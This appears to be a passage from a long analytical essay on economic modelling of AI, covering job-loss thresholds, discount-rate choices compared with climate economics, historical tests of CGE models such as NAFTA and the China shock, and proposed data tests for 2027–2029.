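The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, and an AI copy costs the same as the lowest wage that people will accept. In one simulation, AI works alongside people in a mixed firm. As its task skills improve from 3 to 3.3, the firm steadily cuts its coders and writers from 4.6 to none. In the other, people and AI work in separate firms. AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. When coordination reaches about 0.85, the AI firms become cheaper and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

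The loss is sudden because firms staffed only by people survive only as long as their output per dollar of wages, at the lowest wage workers will accept, exceeds an AI firm's output per dollar of computing. The loss also happens well before coordination reaches 1, so the absence of giant AI firms is not a sign that jobs are safe. Gradual replacement can also be fast. In the mixed firm, a 10% improvement in AI's skills was enough to replace every coder and writer.

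The jump is this large partly because the example is simple. All the coders are identical, as are all the writers, and everyone has the same minimum wage. If some firms had loyal customers or some people would accept lower pay, the human firms would close over a range of AI capability instead of at one point. They could still all close within a short time if AI improves quickly. The paper also shows that the gradual pattern can turn into the sudden one as AI improves, so a modeller who extends a trend from the early job losses could miss a later spike.

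Imas, Koh and Legg stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They name regulation, rivalry between AI suppliers and limited capacity as obstacles to a single giant firm. They also think today's AI is still poor at coordination. In 2025 tests they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. Those systems are now old, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents.

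A standard CGE model cannot contain either threshold because it assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling a firm's inputs exactly doubles its output. *Organizing Intelligence* proves that, with constant returns, its model gives the same results as an ordinary task model, in which only the assignment of tasks matters, not firm size.

### How far the comparison with climate holds

Climate scientists have evidence for tipping points. Greenland ice cores record past temperature jumps of around ten degrees within decades, and physical laws explain why an ice sheet that has lost height goes on melting. Economists have no record of an economy in which machines did the research or AI agents ran whole firms. They have to infer the returns to research from periods when people did it, and Imas, Koh and Legg assume the values they use for coordination.

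The AI thresholds also lack some features of a tipping point. The research threshold is hard to reverse once growth has taken off, but crossing it doesn't change the economy abruptly. Crossing the firm threshold does, but in the model the change reverses if computing becomes expensive again, because human firms can reopen at no cost. Real firms would have lost their staff and customers by then, so a modeller who wants to study reversal has to add the cost of replacing them.

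The largest difference is that crossing an AI threshold may be good. Weitzman's argument concerns losses, and the usual measures of welfare weigh losses much more heavily than gains. With η at 2, becoming infinitely rich adds only as much to welfare as halving consumption takes away. The planner is therefore indifferent to an even bet between the two, although the expected income is infinite. Whether an AI boom looks worth a risk of disaster can thus depend more on η than on any assumption about AI.

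Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the harm. Growth takes off only after AI has strengthened nearly every link, whereas an attacker using AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one. A projection could therefore show slow growth for decades and still leave out a serious early risk.

### Modelling on both sides of a threshold

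A modeller can often work out where the threshold is before running anything. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Setting Φ to 1 gives the critical speed of automation, which is 2.25% a year if σ is 0.1, 1.75% if it is 0.3 and 1.25% if it is 0.5.

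Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has actually proceeded at 1.7% a year. They derived this rate by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year since 1920, a method they call heroic, and they also test how their historical results change if the true rate is half as large. Given this uncertainty, the historical economy could be on either side of the threshold of about 1.75% a year, above which growth explodes. Readers learn more from that threshold than from a growth rate for 2075.

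The modeller should then run cases on both sides of the threshold and keep the results separate. If nine runs end with output three times today's and one ends with output 1,000 times today's, the average is about 103 times, which is close to none of them. As with agent-based models, the share of runs that cross the threshold is more useful, provided that the modeller samples related parameters jointly. Rising and colleagues make this point about climate models, where physical constraints tie some parameters to one another. In an AI model, faster progress in software and faster automation of other work probably go together, and sampling them independently would make the extreme cases look too rare.

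Rising and colleagues also warn that in many simulations the planner has perfect knowledge within each run. Someone who knows that growth will explode invests differently from someone who sees a 10% chance of it. Stochastic optimisation, in which decision-makers learn over time, can represent the second person and put a value on waiting or buying insurance. It takes much more computing, so a modeller may have to model industries in less detail.

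The length of a model's time step can also hide a threshold. With Φ = 2 and initial growth of 4%, output should become infinite in year 25. In a simple simulation that updates the growth rate once a year, output in year 25 is 11 times its starting level. With updates every five years, the interval DICE uses, output is only four times its starting level. If halving the step changes the result this much, the smooth path is a numerical error.

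## Choosing a discount rate

A modeller needs a discount rate to put a single value on a whole path over time, but not to trace how a given shock changes prices, wages and jobs. Lennox and Dixon compared Australia with and without generative AI in the long run, which didn't require weighing one year against another. But the 16.2% rise in consumption they found leaves out what Australians would give up while building the extra capital. To set that early loss against the later gain, a modeller has to decide what a dollar in 2030 is worth compared with a dollar in 2050.

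Planner models like DICE and GATE need a discount rate to produce any projection, because the planner invests more when the future counts for more. Changing the rate therefore changes the projected growth as well as the value placed on it. Models with households that save for old age also contain a rate of impatience, but there it describes behaviour, and the modeller can check it against saving data. Economists have long argued over whether a rate that describes how people save should also determine how much the welfare of future people counts.

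### Stern against Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government called for deep cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus's DICE model favoured modest cuts that became stricter over time. Both economists used the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, and disagreed mostly because they put different numbers into it. The Nordhaus row uses the values in the version of DICE he published soon after Stern's review.

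| | Impatience (δ) | η | Growth (g) | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less, so δ should be positive only to reflect the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. His 0.1% a year implies that humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. According to UK government guidance on public spending, this conflicted with the standard official rate, which included 0.5% for pure impatience. Stern considered including impatience indefensible where a decision would irreversibly transfer wealth from future people to present ones. Removing that 0.5% raises the present value of a harm a century away by about 65%.

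Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that a model has to fit observed returns and saving rates, and he tested the point in DICE. With his own values, the optimal carbon price for 2005 was $17 a tonne of carbon. Changing only δ, to 0.1%, raised it to $159. When he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched market returns, the price fell to just under $20.

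That last run is the most useful part of the exchange because it shows that a modeller can accept Stern's ethical claim about δ and still get Nordhaus's policy. A high η also discounts the future if future people will be richer. Stern projected that consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to about $81,000 with severe climate damage. Nordhaus was not persuaded that people on $7,600 should make sacrifices for people on $81,000.

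Nordhaus also calculated that applying Stern's values to the whole economy would nearly double the world's saving rate and cut current consumption by about 14%. If scientists found that damage worth 0.01% of output would begin in 2200 and last forever, he calculated that Stern's values would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now to prevent it. A simpler calculation with a constant population gives about 8%, which is still strangely high.

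Some of Stern's supporters might prefer to use the low rate only for climate policy. Nordhaus called this a roundabout way of limiting warming and said that governments that want a limit should impose it directly. He also pointed out that equal treatment of generations is only one ethical position. Another is that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited, which is compatible with many rates.

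Stern, in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, attributed his critics' errors partly to their neglect of how large the damage could be and partly to problems with market information. The size of the damage matters because the Ramsey rule applies only to small changes to a path whose growth is already known, so it can't be used to value a disaster that would change that growth. Market rates are an incomplete guide over such long periods because people who aren't born yet take no part in setting interest rates, and the return on shares includes a reward for risk.

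Empirical evidence can't settle the dispute. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, says that economists have no consensus on the correct rate, and that a modeller free to choose such inputs can get almost any result. Nordhaus's calculations are a good reason to reject Stern's pair of values as a description of how people save, but they don't show that future people matter less.

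### What governments use now

The discount rates used by US agencies have changed twice in three years. From 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* explains that the 3% rate reflected how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and the 7% rate reflected the return on capital. In November 2023, the office revised its guidance and made 2% the central rate. Harm of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

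President Trump revoked the 2023 guidance in 2025 and reinstated the older version, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In May 2025 the budget office told agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless a law requires it, according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). On 12 February 2026 Trump revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. That finding had required the government to regulate the gases. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges.

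The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, defends a 7% discount rate by arguing that the New York Stock Exchange has returned that much, after inflation, over two centuries. The market return is a reasonable test of whether a government should spend a dollar or leave it invested in shares. It works less well for valuing a harm to someone else, unless the government actually invests the money and gives that person the proceeds.

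Climate researchers have mostly kept using the Ramsey rule. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows the method that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023. For a near-term rate of 2%, the agency used δ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, which imply growth of about 1.5% a year. In each simulated future, the rate rises and falls with that future's growth.

### When growth is fast

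AI modellers should copy that feature, because growth is the thing they disagree about most. With δ at 1%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth this much today:

| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 74 cents | 23 cents |
| η = 2 | 61 cents | 7 cents |

Stern's argument for a near-zero δ makes little difference here. At 15% growth and η = 1, cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the present value of a dollar received in ten years from 23 cents to about 25. The choice of η matters far more over ten years of very fast growth.

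A common mistake is to project a boom and then discount its gains at an ordinary 3%, which values a dollar received in ten years at 74 cents today. If the model projects 15% growth, the implied discount rate is 16% and that dollar is worth only 23 cents. But 16% is also wrong for valuing the boom itself, because a discount rate applies to small changes around a given growth path, and the boom changes the path. Stern raised this objection about large climate damages, and it applies to large gains too. Suppose consumption is 100 today and grows for ten years at either 2% or 15%. It reaches 122 at the lower rate and 405 at the higher, so the boom adds 283 in the tenth year. That gain is worth 210 today if discounted at 3%, and 64 at 16%. With η = 1, the correct method is to compare utility on the two paths in that year and convert the difference into today's consumption, which gives about 109.

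Averaging the discount rates of several possible futures also gives too low a present value, for the same reason that a modest chance of explosive growth barely moves long-term bond yields. If growth of 2% and 15% are equally likely and η is 1, discounting at the average rate of 9.5% makes the dollar worth 40 cents, but the average of its two values in the table is 49 cents.

### Whose consumption is growing

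The g in the formula is usually average consumption growth across the whole population, but in an AI boom almost everyone's consumption may grow much faster or slower than that. For someone whose consumption falls by 2% a year, the same formula with δ = 1% and η = 1 gives a rate of −1%. A dollar in ten years is worth $1.11 to that person now, because they will be poorer when they receive it.

Suppose workers initially account for 60% of consumption and owners of capital for the rest. If total consumption grows by 15% a year for ten years while workers' consumption falls by 2% a year, owners' consumption must grow by an average of about 24% a year. A dollar in ten years is then worth about 10 cents to an owner, compared with 23 cents if the discount rate is based on growth in total consumption.

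Discounting at the average rate of 16% would distort real decisions. For example, a fund might cost 50 cents per worker now and pay each worker a dollar in ten years. An analyst using the average rate would reject it as worth less than half its cost, although the workers would gladly pay for it themselves. The same rate would make a project that pays only the owners look more than twice as good as it should.

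Market rates don't determine which discount rate to use. In Maresca's model in which workers can't own risky assets, the safe interest rate is close to zero while shares return over 20%, so "the market rate" could mean either. It is better to calculate welfare separately for each group and state how much weight each group gets. That weighting is also an ethical choice, which a single discount rate hides.

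### What the AI models chose

*GATE* sets its default discount rate at 5%, with a permitted range of 3% to 7%, and η at 1.45. The 5% seems to come from confusing two rates. Epoch AI describes it as a consumption discount rate and supports it by citing the rates that governments apply to future consumption. But the planner's equation applies it to satisfaction, so it takes the place of δ, and the planner then discounts for growth as well. At ordinary growth of 2%, the full rate on dollars is 5% + 1.45 × 2%, or 7.9%. If Epoch AI meant the full rate to be 5%, δ should be about 2.1%.

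Correcting this would not make the model's results more believable, because a less impatient planner should invest more, which would widen the gap between GATE's optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025 and what companies spent.

Stern's discount rate of 0.1% would not work in GATE. The model adds up each person's satisfaction, and by default its population grows by 0.25% a year, so later years would get more weight than earlier ones and total welfare would have no limit.

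Infinite totals are a general hazard in models of fast growth. If growth continues at g for ever, the sum of future satisfaction is finite only when

δ > (1 − η) × g

The sum of discounted utility is finite only if the rate of pure time preference, δ, exceeds (1 − η)g, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility and g is the growth rate of consumption. With positive growth and η above 1, any positive δ meets this condition. With η at 0.7 and growth of 15%, δ has to exceed 4.5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines whether a planner should build transformative AI that might cause a catastrophe, and its answer depends heavily on η. With η at 0.7, the calculation is undefined at a δ of 0.2%, and at higher values of δ the planner builds AI in nearly every case. With η at 2, the planner never builds it at any of the growth and discount rates the paper tries.

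Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) set η to zero in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their planner cares only about total output, net of damage, and discounts it at 4% to match a risk-free interest rate. The planner decides how quickly industries should switch from an old technology, which improves by 2% a year, to a new one that improves faster but may prove harmful. The model assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage in each affected industry would then be one to five times its output, and half the industries that had switched could not switch back.

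Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 3% by year 40. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its disasters are bigger, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them.

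How much of this comes from the 4%? Their formula gives the following times to full adoption when only the discount rate changes:

| Discount rate | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | By 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 43 years | 59 years |
| 5% | 36 years | 32 years |
| 7% | 28 years | 20 years |

Raising the discount rate by one percentage point nearly halves the delay for the faster technology and reverses which of the two is delayed longer. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster improvement means less adoption after some date, and that the opposite can hold before it. At 5% or 7%, adoption is complete before that date. The exact rate affects the paradox in their example but not their warning about irreversible harm.

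Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no solution if the technology improves faster than the discount rate, because the benefits become infinite. With a 4% discount rate, it therefore can't represent an economy growing by 15% a year. Adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth approaches the discount rate, but that limit is a poor guide to policy because it comes from comparing a finite delay with a nearly infinite future. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they assumed risk neutrality for simplicity and that risk aversion can matter a great deal.

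### Broughel's objection

The economist James Broughel objected to the paper in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that generally opposes regulation. Broughel argues that the Ramsey framework, which underpins cost-benefit analysis and the social cost of carbon, rests on "shaky scientific ground", and that AI economics is now adopting it. He also fears that academic research on AI will serve a policy agenda chosen in advance, as he thinks climate research has.

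He was responding to Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper. They said in its abstract that faster growth means slower adoption if damage is proportional to the productivity gains. In the published abstract, they added the condition that the damage must also be large.

A defender of the Ramsey approach would reply that comparing costs now with benefits later requires giving the future some weight. Refusing to discount means choosing a rate of zero, and using the stock market's 7% is also a choice. The Ramsey rule at least separates impatience from the effect of growing richer, so critics can dispute each number. The rule also does not favour regulation, since Stern and Nordhaus both used it and reached opposite conclusions about how fast to act.

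This reply answers the charge that the framework itself is at fault. It is less convincing on the risk of modellers steering the result, because Pindyck, who does not oppose strict climate policy, makes much the same complaint about their freedom to choose inputs. It also does not address the representative household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which receives all the gains and bears all the damage.

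## Testing a model against what happened

Evidence can't settle the discount rate, but anyone can later compare the wages, prices and jobs in a projection with published figures.

Testing a model requires a period, or a kind of change, that the modeller didn't use to choose its parameters. Matching the base year isn't a test, because calibration guarantees it. Economists have compared old forecasts with outcomes, rerun models over past periods with the observed changes fed in, and checked whether prices in one modelled market vary as much as they do in the real one. Valenzuela, Hertel and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Global CGE Model Validity Using Agricultural Price Volatility*, accept operations researcher Saul Gass's view that such tests can invalidate a model but never conclusively validate it.

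### What the trade models missed

The best-known test concerns the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared what three of the most prominent models had predicted with what happened. The models had drastically underestimated the growth of trade and missed much of its pattern across industries.

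Kehoe, in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, later examined one of them, Horacio Sobarzo's, in more detail. The table gives some of the changes in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada between 1989 and 2009, relative to Mexican GDP:

| Industry | Actual | Sobarzo's model | Kehoe's simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +219% | −3% | +116% |
| Food | +129% | −5% | +95% |
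| Non-electrical machinery | +116% | +21% | +77% |
| Metal products | +95% | +10% | +91% |
| Leather | +60% | 0% | +246% |
| Wood | +3% | +12% | +66% |

Across all 21 industries, the correlation with the outcome was −0.12 for Sobarzo's predictions and 0.47 for the simple rule's. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match of the pattern, and 0 would be no match.

Kehoe traces the failure to how these models represent trade. Under the Armington assumption, buyers treat each country's version of a product as a different good, and the modeller sets their taste for each version from base-year spending. With an elasticity of 5, removing a 10% tariff raises imports by about 61% if nothing else changes. Imports of $100 million become $161 million, but imports of $100,000 become only $161,000, and a product that nobody imported stays at zero.

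In reality, trade grew most in products that countries had hardly traded before. Canada sold 1,855 products to Mexico, and 1,326 of them together made up only a tenth of the value of those exports. Under Kehoe's rule, an industry will grow faster if more of its trade consists of such products. He admits that the rule has no theory behind it.

A CGE model of AI has the same weakness wherever growth comes from things that firms hardly sold in the base year. Lennox and Dixon avoid it for AI itself by estimating AI use from exposure scores instead of 2019 spending. But their 45 industries are those of 2019, so a new industry can't appear.

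### Were the newer models better?

Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, ran the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) on four later trade deals, two signed by the United States and two by China. They set tariffs between the partners to zero and compared the predicted growth of each industry's trade with its actual growth between 2002 and 2015. The correlation between the two averaged zero across the eight trade flows. Predictions based on each industry's share of least-traded products had an average correlation of 0.49 with actual growth. They had already excluded two cases where other factors clearly affected trade, including American petroleum exports to Chile, which soared after the fracking boom.

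They also tested a newer model of NAFTA by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, and its correlations averaged −0.01. Removing the links between industries from that model hardly changed the result. This is worrying because tracing a shock along supply chains is one of the main reasons to use a CGE model.

*Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015) gives a much more favourable picture. It ran newer models on data from around 1990 with the trade barriers removed. A model in which producers within an industry differ in productivity predicted that the share of the three countries' trade that they do with one another would rise by 25.9%, and it rose by 26.1%. Across 32 trade flows, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

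Part of the disagreement comes from which trade flows each team counted. Kehoe and colleagues gave trade between Canada and Mexico a third of the weight in their average, while Fox and colleagues left it out. Every model predicted this trade badly, but it is only about 1% of NAFTA trade. Without it, the average for Caliendo and Parro's model rises from −0.01 to 0.27.

The rest is harder to dismiss, but Fox and colleagues knew the outcome when they chose their methods. Their GTAP runs did well with every elasticity set at 8 and fell far short with every elasticity at 3. A modeller in 1992 would have had to choose between those values without knowing the outcome.

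Dixon and Rimmer also object that Kehoe's original comparison measured predictions of NAFTA's effect alone against changes that had many causes. One model had predicted that the agreement would raise Mexican exports by 50.8%, and they rose by 140.6% between 1988 and 1999. The peso also collapsed in those years. This is a strong objection to comparing total exports, but a weaker defense of the poor predictions for individual industries, because a cheaper peso should have helped most exporters.

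CGE models have also had successes. Kehoe and colleagues report that a model of Spain's 1986 tax reform predicted its effects well overall, after the modellers had allowed for unforeseeable events such as a drought.

### Measuring the elasticities

Much depends on the elasticities, but economists can estimate them. In *How confident can we be of CGE-based assessments of Free Trade Agreements?*, Hertel, Hummels and colleagues did this using differences in the cost of shipping the same product to different countries. If freight and tariffs add 5% to the price of a Chilean product in one country and 15% in another, the difference in what the two countries buy shows how sensitive buyers are to price.

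New elasticities for 40 product groups, estimated from 187,000 observations, averaged 7.0, compared with the 5.3 that GTAP modellers had been using. The spread across groups was more surprising. For natural gas, the elasticity rose from 5.6 to 34.4, though the new estimate came from only eight observations. For miscellaneous minerals, it fell from 5.6 to 1.8.

Hertel and colleagues then solved the model repeatedly, with elasticities drawn from the estimated ranges, to project the effects of a proposed free trade area across the Americas. The projected rise in Mexican imports had a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 9.4%. The welfare results were more than twelve times as sensitive to the trade elasticities as to the model's other parameters.

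These intervals account only for error in the trade elasticities. They are calculated as if the Armington assumption were correct, although Kehoe blames that assumption for the failure on NAFTA. Governments never created the free trade area, so nobody can check the projection.

AI modellers could use the same method. The price of AI of a given quality falls at different times for different tasks, so they could estimate how readily firms replace labour with AI from how firms respond to each fall in price.

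### Feeding in what actually happened

Dixon and Rimmer (2009), in *Forecasting with a CGE model*, tried to separate a model's own errors from errors in its inputs. They used USAGE, a model of the US economy that covers about 500 commodities.

They first fixed the output, trade and consumption of each commodity at the values observed from 1992 to 1998, and used the model to solve for the changes in technology and tastes that would explain those values. They then carried those changes forward to 2005, adding only the official economic and energy forecasts available by 1998.

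The average error in 2005 output was 18.9%, which is large when total output grew by 21.6%. But extending each commodity's earlier trend would have produced an average error of about 33%, so the model removed 42% of the error of that simple method. Dixon and Rimmer then replaced their inputs with the true values, one group at a time:

| What the model was given | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only what was known in 1998 | 18.9% |
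| Also the actual economic totals and energy figures | 17.7% |
| Also the actual trade conditions and tariffs | 11.6% |
| Also the actual changes in technology and tastes | 4.6% |
| Also every other outside input | 0% |

The error falls to zero by construction, because Dixon and Rimmer used the same model to calculate the "actual" changes in technology and tastes, choosing whatever values made it reproduce 2005. The table still shows which missing information matters. Perfect forecasts of GDP and energy would have removed just over a point of error, while knowing how technology, tastes and trade would change removed most of it. An AI modeller should therefore worry more about how AI changes each industry than about the forecast for total growth.

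Railways had invested heavily before 1998, so the trend implied that output of railway equipment would grow by another 90%. The model predicted growth of only 1.5%, because it also tracked how much capital the railways had already bought and how little that capital was earning. Output fell by 9%, so the model came much closer than the trend but missed the decline. A projection of data-centre construction also needs to track existing capital and its returns.

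For asbestos products, the model inferred from 1990s data that vehicle makers were using more asbestos, and projected that trend forward. It predicted that output would grow by 51%, but output fell by 40%. A forecast that took the health warnings about asbestos into account would have been more accurate.

Modellers who rerun history are also tempted to adjust a model until it fits. Valenzuela and colleagues describe a 1997 study that ran the GTAP model over East Asia's growth in the 1980s. At first, the model got the direction of changes in trade shares right but little else. The researcher then raised the trade elasticities by 20% and split labour into skilled and unskilled, which greatly improved the fit. But the 1980s could no longer serve as a test, because the researcher had used that decade to adjust the model.

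### Checking one market

Large reforms are rare and take years, so Valenzuela and colleagues used the weather, which brings a shock every year. They estimated how much of each region's wheat output was unpredictable, using data from 1966 to 2002. They then fed random harvest shocks of that size into the GTAP model and compared the resulting price swings with the actual swings from 1990 to 2001.

The model matched price swings well in Australia, Canada and China. Elsewhere it mostly overstated them in importing countries and understated them in exporting ones. In the United States, a large exporter, the standard deviation of yearly price changes was 15.8%, compared with 11.5% in the model.

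The pattern of errors indicated that the model had left out how governments in importing countries often shield their markets from world prices. In Japan, a 10% rise in the world price raised the domestic price by only about 0.05% in the same year. When importers don't adjust, exporters' prices have to move more. Once Valenzuela and colleagues added this shielding to the model, the American figure rose to 13.7%. This was a partial fix, because the correlation between simulated and observed swings across eight countries rose only from 0.28 to 0.37.

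### The China shock

A model that fixes total employment, as the standard GTAP model does, can't show a town losing its factories and finding nothing to replace them, which happened to many American towns because of imports from China.

*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which depended on industries that competed with Chinese goods, such as furniture. To separate China's growing capacity from changes in American demand, it used China's exports to other rich countries. Where Chinese competition grew more, factory employment fell, unemployment rose, and more people stopped looking for work. Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period.

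Few of these workers moved to other jobs or other places, although economists had expected most of them to. A later study by the same three authors found that the worst-affected places still had lower employment in 2019, even though Chinese competition had stopped growing around 2010.

Comparing places measures only relative changes, and this limitation applies equally to studies of AI. If employment in exposed towns falls by 2% relative to other towns, the exposed towns may have lost 2% while the rest stayed level, or lost 1% while the rest gained 1%, for example because cheaper imports left people with more to spend. Working out the national total takes a general-equilibrium model.

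Caliendo and Parro, with Maximiliano Dvorkin, published a general-equilibrium model in 2019 in which moving between states and industries is costly for workers. They estimate that Chinese competition cost the United States about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16% of the decline in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2007, and that the country as a whole gained. General-equilibrium models can therefore represent slow adjustment if their builders include it, as these three did after local studies had measured it.

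### What the 2026 figures can test

US national figures show no sharp break so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 and hiring stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average annual increase since the late 1940s.

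The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that the labour share, measured as employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share has drifted down since about 1970, so a record low doesn't show that AI is the cause. The measure also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so its level isn't comparable with the 60% labour share that many AI models start from, though its change can be compared with the change a model projects.

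Evidence on occupations exposed to AI is mixed. Lennox and Dixon cite two 2025 studies that found effects concentrated among entry-level workers and in occupations that rely on complex reasoning. Another study they cite found fewer job adverts for the roles most open to automation. They consider such patterns typical of the early years of a general-purpose technology and a poor guide to its long-run effects.

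Layoff counts are also of little use for testing a model. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a December 2026 Fortune article. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Why a slow start fits both paths

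Suppose AI adds 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026. On a modest path it adds the same amount every year, while on a steep path its contribution doubles each year. Other causes typically move yearly productivity growth up or down by about a percentage point, and if those movements are independent, they partly cancel out over time.

| Year | AI's contribution, modest path | AI's contribution, steep path | Gap in output per hour since 2026 | Typical size of other movements since 2026 |
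|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2029 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2030 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

The paths are identical in 2026, and the gap between them doesn't reach twice the typical noise until 2030. Statisticians will publish the 2030 figures in early 2031. If the doubling starts two years later, the answer won't come until early 2033.

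By the same arithmetic, the gap between Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's of 0.68 would take almost eleven years to reach twice the noise, and both forecasts cover only ten years.

### Tests with dates

Growth data will soon provide a clear test of some projections. GATE's default run projected more AI investment in 2025 than occurred, and it projects that world output will grow by 23% in 2027. Growth figures for that year will appear in early 2028, and a figure near the usual 3% would rule out the default settings, but not the feedback loop between AI and investment.

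Comparing office workers' pay with other workers' pay should distinguish the scenarios sooner than national totals, because a recession or an oil shock affects both groups. Overall unemployment in 2030 differs by only 0.7 points between the Anthropic Institute's modest and substantial scenarios, while office workers' pay falls behind that of others by about 0.7 points in the first and 6 in the second. The US government publishes pay growth by occupational group every quarter. A reasonable test would use the figures for the end of 2028, due in early 2029. If office pay has fallen more than 2 points further behind than its earlier trend implies, the modest scenario is doubtful. If the gap has hardly changed, the substantial scenario would require a sudden acceleration.

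That test could miss a steep path if employers cut jobs instead of pay, so a second test uses unemployment. Office workers normally have lower unemployment than other workers, and if they lost that advantage by the end of 2028, it would also count against the modest path. Hiring may give an earlier sign, since firms can stop recruiting beginners before they dismiss anyone. By the end of 2027, monthly surveys should show whether any weakness has spread from new recruits to experienced staff.

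Modellers can already test an economic model of AI against the rise in Chinese imports to the United States. They can feed that shock into the model's labour market and check whether the worst-hit workers are still struggling ten years later, as many were in reality. If the simulated workers all find new jobs within two or three years, the model probably also understates how much a fast AI transition would hurt workers. The comparison isn't exact, because AI may hit large cities with many employers instead of isolated factory towns, but no other recent shock to American jobs has been studied so closely.

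The most informative test follows Dixon and Rimmer. A modeller would save a projection made with 2026 data and, in early 2029, rerun it with the adoption, time savings and AI prices measured for 2028 in place of the assumed values. If most of the projection's error disappears, the AI assumptions were wrong; otherwise, the fault lies in the elasticities or the closure. Adoption and time savings have to come from surveys and experiments, because values calculated with the model itself would shrink the error whether or not the model was right.

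## Reporting results without false precision

By 2029, we will be able to tell from growth and pay data which AI projections were badly wrong, but governments and investors are already using these projections. Until then, readers have to judge a projection by how the modelers report it. Climate economists have argued for more than a decade about whether their results look more certain than they are.

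### Pindyck's charge

Pindyck accepts that early climate-economy models helped economists think clearly, but he objects to using them to set policy because they create "a perception of knowledge and precision that is illusory". He compares them with the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic collapse as resources ran out. Those models left out the effect of rising prices on demand, but people trusted them partly because they ran on a computer.

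Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a tonne, while Stern's results implied more than $200. Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the discount rate, which modellers choose freely. Because that choice largely determines the answer, he calls the model itself "almost a distraction".

He thinks the damage function is worse, because economists have neither theory nor data on what several degrees of warming would do to output. Suppose two modellers agree that 3°C of warming reduces output by 2%. One uses the form in DICE, where T degrees of warming reduce output to 1/(1 + aT²) of what it would have been, and the other replaces the square with a cube. Each chooses *a* to match the 2% loss.

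| Warming | Loss with the square | Loss with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4°C | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 6°C | 7.5% | 14% |

As with Weitzman's steeper curve, the two are almost identical up to 2°C, but at 6°C one loss is almost twice the other.

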